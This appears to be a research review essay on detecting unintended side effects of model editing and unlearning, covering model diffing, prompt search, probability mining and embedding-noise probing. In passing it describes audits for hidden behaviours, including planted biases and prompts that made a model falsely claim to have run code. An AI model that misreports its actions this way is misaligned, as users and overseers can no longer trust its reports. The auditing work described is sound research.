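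This was a fairly easy test because an instruction before every prompt can affect almost any answer. It shows that the method finds broad changes, but a side effect confined to one subject would be harder to find.

The evidence about absent differences is thinner. Pope and colleagues point to the unlearned model, for which none of the 135 Persona descriptions passed. But nobody knows that unlearning left those answers unchanged. If only one description were real, the AUC it would need for an 80% chance of passing is roughly

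0.5 + 4.2/√(3N)

where N is the number of answers the judge rates. With the 400 answers used here, that is 0.62, so a subtler difference could easily go unnoticed. Comparing two copies of the same model, the equivalent of a sham run, would have measured false alarms directly, but the researchers didn't do this.

### The prompts still limit the search

Pope and colleagues would have found no side effects of unlearning Harry Potter if they had used only Persona. They acknowledge that the choice of prompts matters most for changes that appear only in narrow contexts.

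In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) give a clearer example of a search missing a change. They tested two similar search methods on a model from an earlier study, whose training had led it to assume that its user is a woman. Using 1,000 real user prompts, both methods found that the model's answers had become shorter and less detailed, but neither found the assumption. The answers never stated it, and few of the prompts gave the model a reason to. Kempf and colleagues note that their evaluation covers only the differences a method finds, so it can't show how many the method missed.

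A program can also search for new prompts instead of relying on a fixed collection. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes such a search by Chowdhury and colleagues. The search found prompts that made the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B falsely claim to have run code, but about 920,000 attempts produced none that made it recommend hard drugs. Someone still has to name the behaviour before the search begins, and failing to find a prompt doesn't prove that none exists.

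#### Looking beneath the answers

Some changes are visible in a model's probabilities before they affect its answers. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) run the original and changed models on general web text and record which next tokens the changed model favours more than the original does. A model trained on false facts about cake baking and code comments favoured words about both subjects. It also favoured fragments in capital letters, a trace of the headings in its training documents.

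This makes the choice of text less important, but it still matters. On models with deliberately added biases, a single pass found tokens related to about a third of the biases. Some behaviours appeared only when Kocher and colleagues used text in several languages. Also, a small rise in the score for "cake" may never change the model's answers.

Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving Your MNEME*, compare a model's internal activations on general text before and after the change. A language model describes the features that changed, and the researchers match these descriptions to MMLU subjects. After RMU had removed hazardous knowledge from Llama-3-8B, the method named 92% of the subjects in which accuracy had fallen, compared with 47% for random choices. But the score has no penalty for false alarms, so a method that named every subject would get 100%. The test also relies on MMLU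 to identify the damage, so it can't confirm any side effect that MMLU doesn't cover.

### Probing points that are not words

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Edits*, try to avoid the limits of written questions altogether. A language model converts each token of a prompt into an embedding before processing it. The researchers take the embeddings of a CounterFact prompt and add random noise:

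ẽ = e + δ, with δ drawn from N(0, σ²I)

Here e is a token's embedding and δ is a random vector whose components have standard deviation σ. They added δ to the embeddings of the subject, the relation or the whole prompt, then gave the same altered embeddings to the original and edited models. They made 6,000 such inputs from 2,000 prompts, with σ = 0.3.

The main score, embedding stability, is the cosine similarity between the two models' activations at the last token. A score of 100 means their direction did not change. The table compares this score with the specificity scores, in percent, from written questions.

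| Model | Editor | zsRE specificity | CounterFact specificity | Embedding stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | None | 24.7 | 78.7 | 100 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 26.3 | 67.6 | 65.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit | 25.9 | 70.1 | 67.7 |
| GPT-J | None | 27.0 | 83.9 | 100 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 28.0 | 70.8 | 83.7 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 28.3 | 78.6 | 87.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 32.0 | 90.0 | 100 |
| Llama-3-8B | MEMIT | 32.9 | 70.1 | 83.7 |
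| Llama-3-8B | AlphaEdit | 32.8 | 77.2 | 83.3 |

Embedding stability fell by 13 to 35 points while the zsRE scores rose slightly, so the new test detects changes that random questions miss. Its advantage over CounterFact is less clear, because scores on CounterFact's written neighbours also fell, by 5 to 20 points. On Llama-3-8B, those scores differed by 7 points between MEMIT and AlphaEdit, whereas embedding stability was almost the same for both.

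The new score also says nothing directly about answers, because a model can give the same answer from somewhat different activations.

#### Do the points correspond to knowledge?

Liu and colleagues accept that the points may not correspond to facts anyone could write down, so they measure stability rather than correctness. In a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, the points occupy different regions from CounterFact's neighbours. The researchers interpret this as broader coverage of the model's knowledge, but the points could also lie in regions that no real text would occupy.

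Some evidence suggests that models handle unfamiliar points sensibly. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) reports that models given a point between the embeddings of "apples" and "bananas", which matched no known token, treated it as a concept with definite properties. However, that point lay on the line between two words, whereas random noise will usually lead away from both.

Meng and colleagues used similar noise to disrupt knowledge. They removed the information a model needs to answer, to see which parts of the network restore the answer. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), noise of this kind produced repeated characters, code fragments or other degenerate text in 6 of 10 test cases. Whether σ = 0.3 is enough to cause such disruption depends on how widely a model's embeddings vary, which Liu and colleagues don't report.

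Very small noise causes the opposite problem. A point close to the prompt for an edited fact is practically a rewording of that prompt, so the edited model should respond to it differently from the original model. Embedding stability would then fall because the edit had worked. Written control sets are affected by the same contamination.

The best evidence that the points matter comes from using them in editing. Liu and colleagues added a penalty to AlphaEdit for changing the model's predictions at such points. On Llama-3-8B, this raised CounterFact specificity from 77.2% to 80.0%, recovering about a fifth of the loss. Protecting the points therefore also protected some real neighbours, but the edits carried over slightly less well to rewordings.

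Researchers can also measure small internal changes with prompts whose meaning is known. *FisherEdit* (2026) tracks how far activations move on ten written neighbourhood prompts per edit, and *KLOD* (2026) measures KL divergence on written control prompts. Both methods search less widely for side effects, but a reader can understand each prompt.

### Judging what the search finds

Researchers who search a model's free-form answers for side effects don't have to predict which questions an intervention will affect. They still have to choose where to look and decide afterward what should have stayed the same.

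The Albanian edits show why someone still has to make that decision. If the model says that Seyler died in Tirana, the edit has worked. Saying that he died in Albania is a consequence of the edit, while describing American actors as Albanian dissidents is damage. A search could report all three as a greater tendency to mention Albania, and the p-value would not help separate them.

Training on reasoning traces produced a harder case. The model explained its reasoning step by step, as intended, but it also rejected harmful requests more consistently. Nobody had asked for the second change, but many developers would welcome it. The researcher can still apply the rules of dependence, retraining and purpose, but after seeing the result may be tempted to choose whichever rule lets them excuse it.

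One safeguard is to write new control questions after each discovery. Someone who hasn't seen the changed model's answers can decide what should stay the same, and the researcher can then test the model on those questions. This isn't possible with a random point in embedding space, because there is no question for that person to read.
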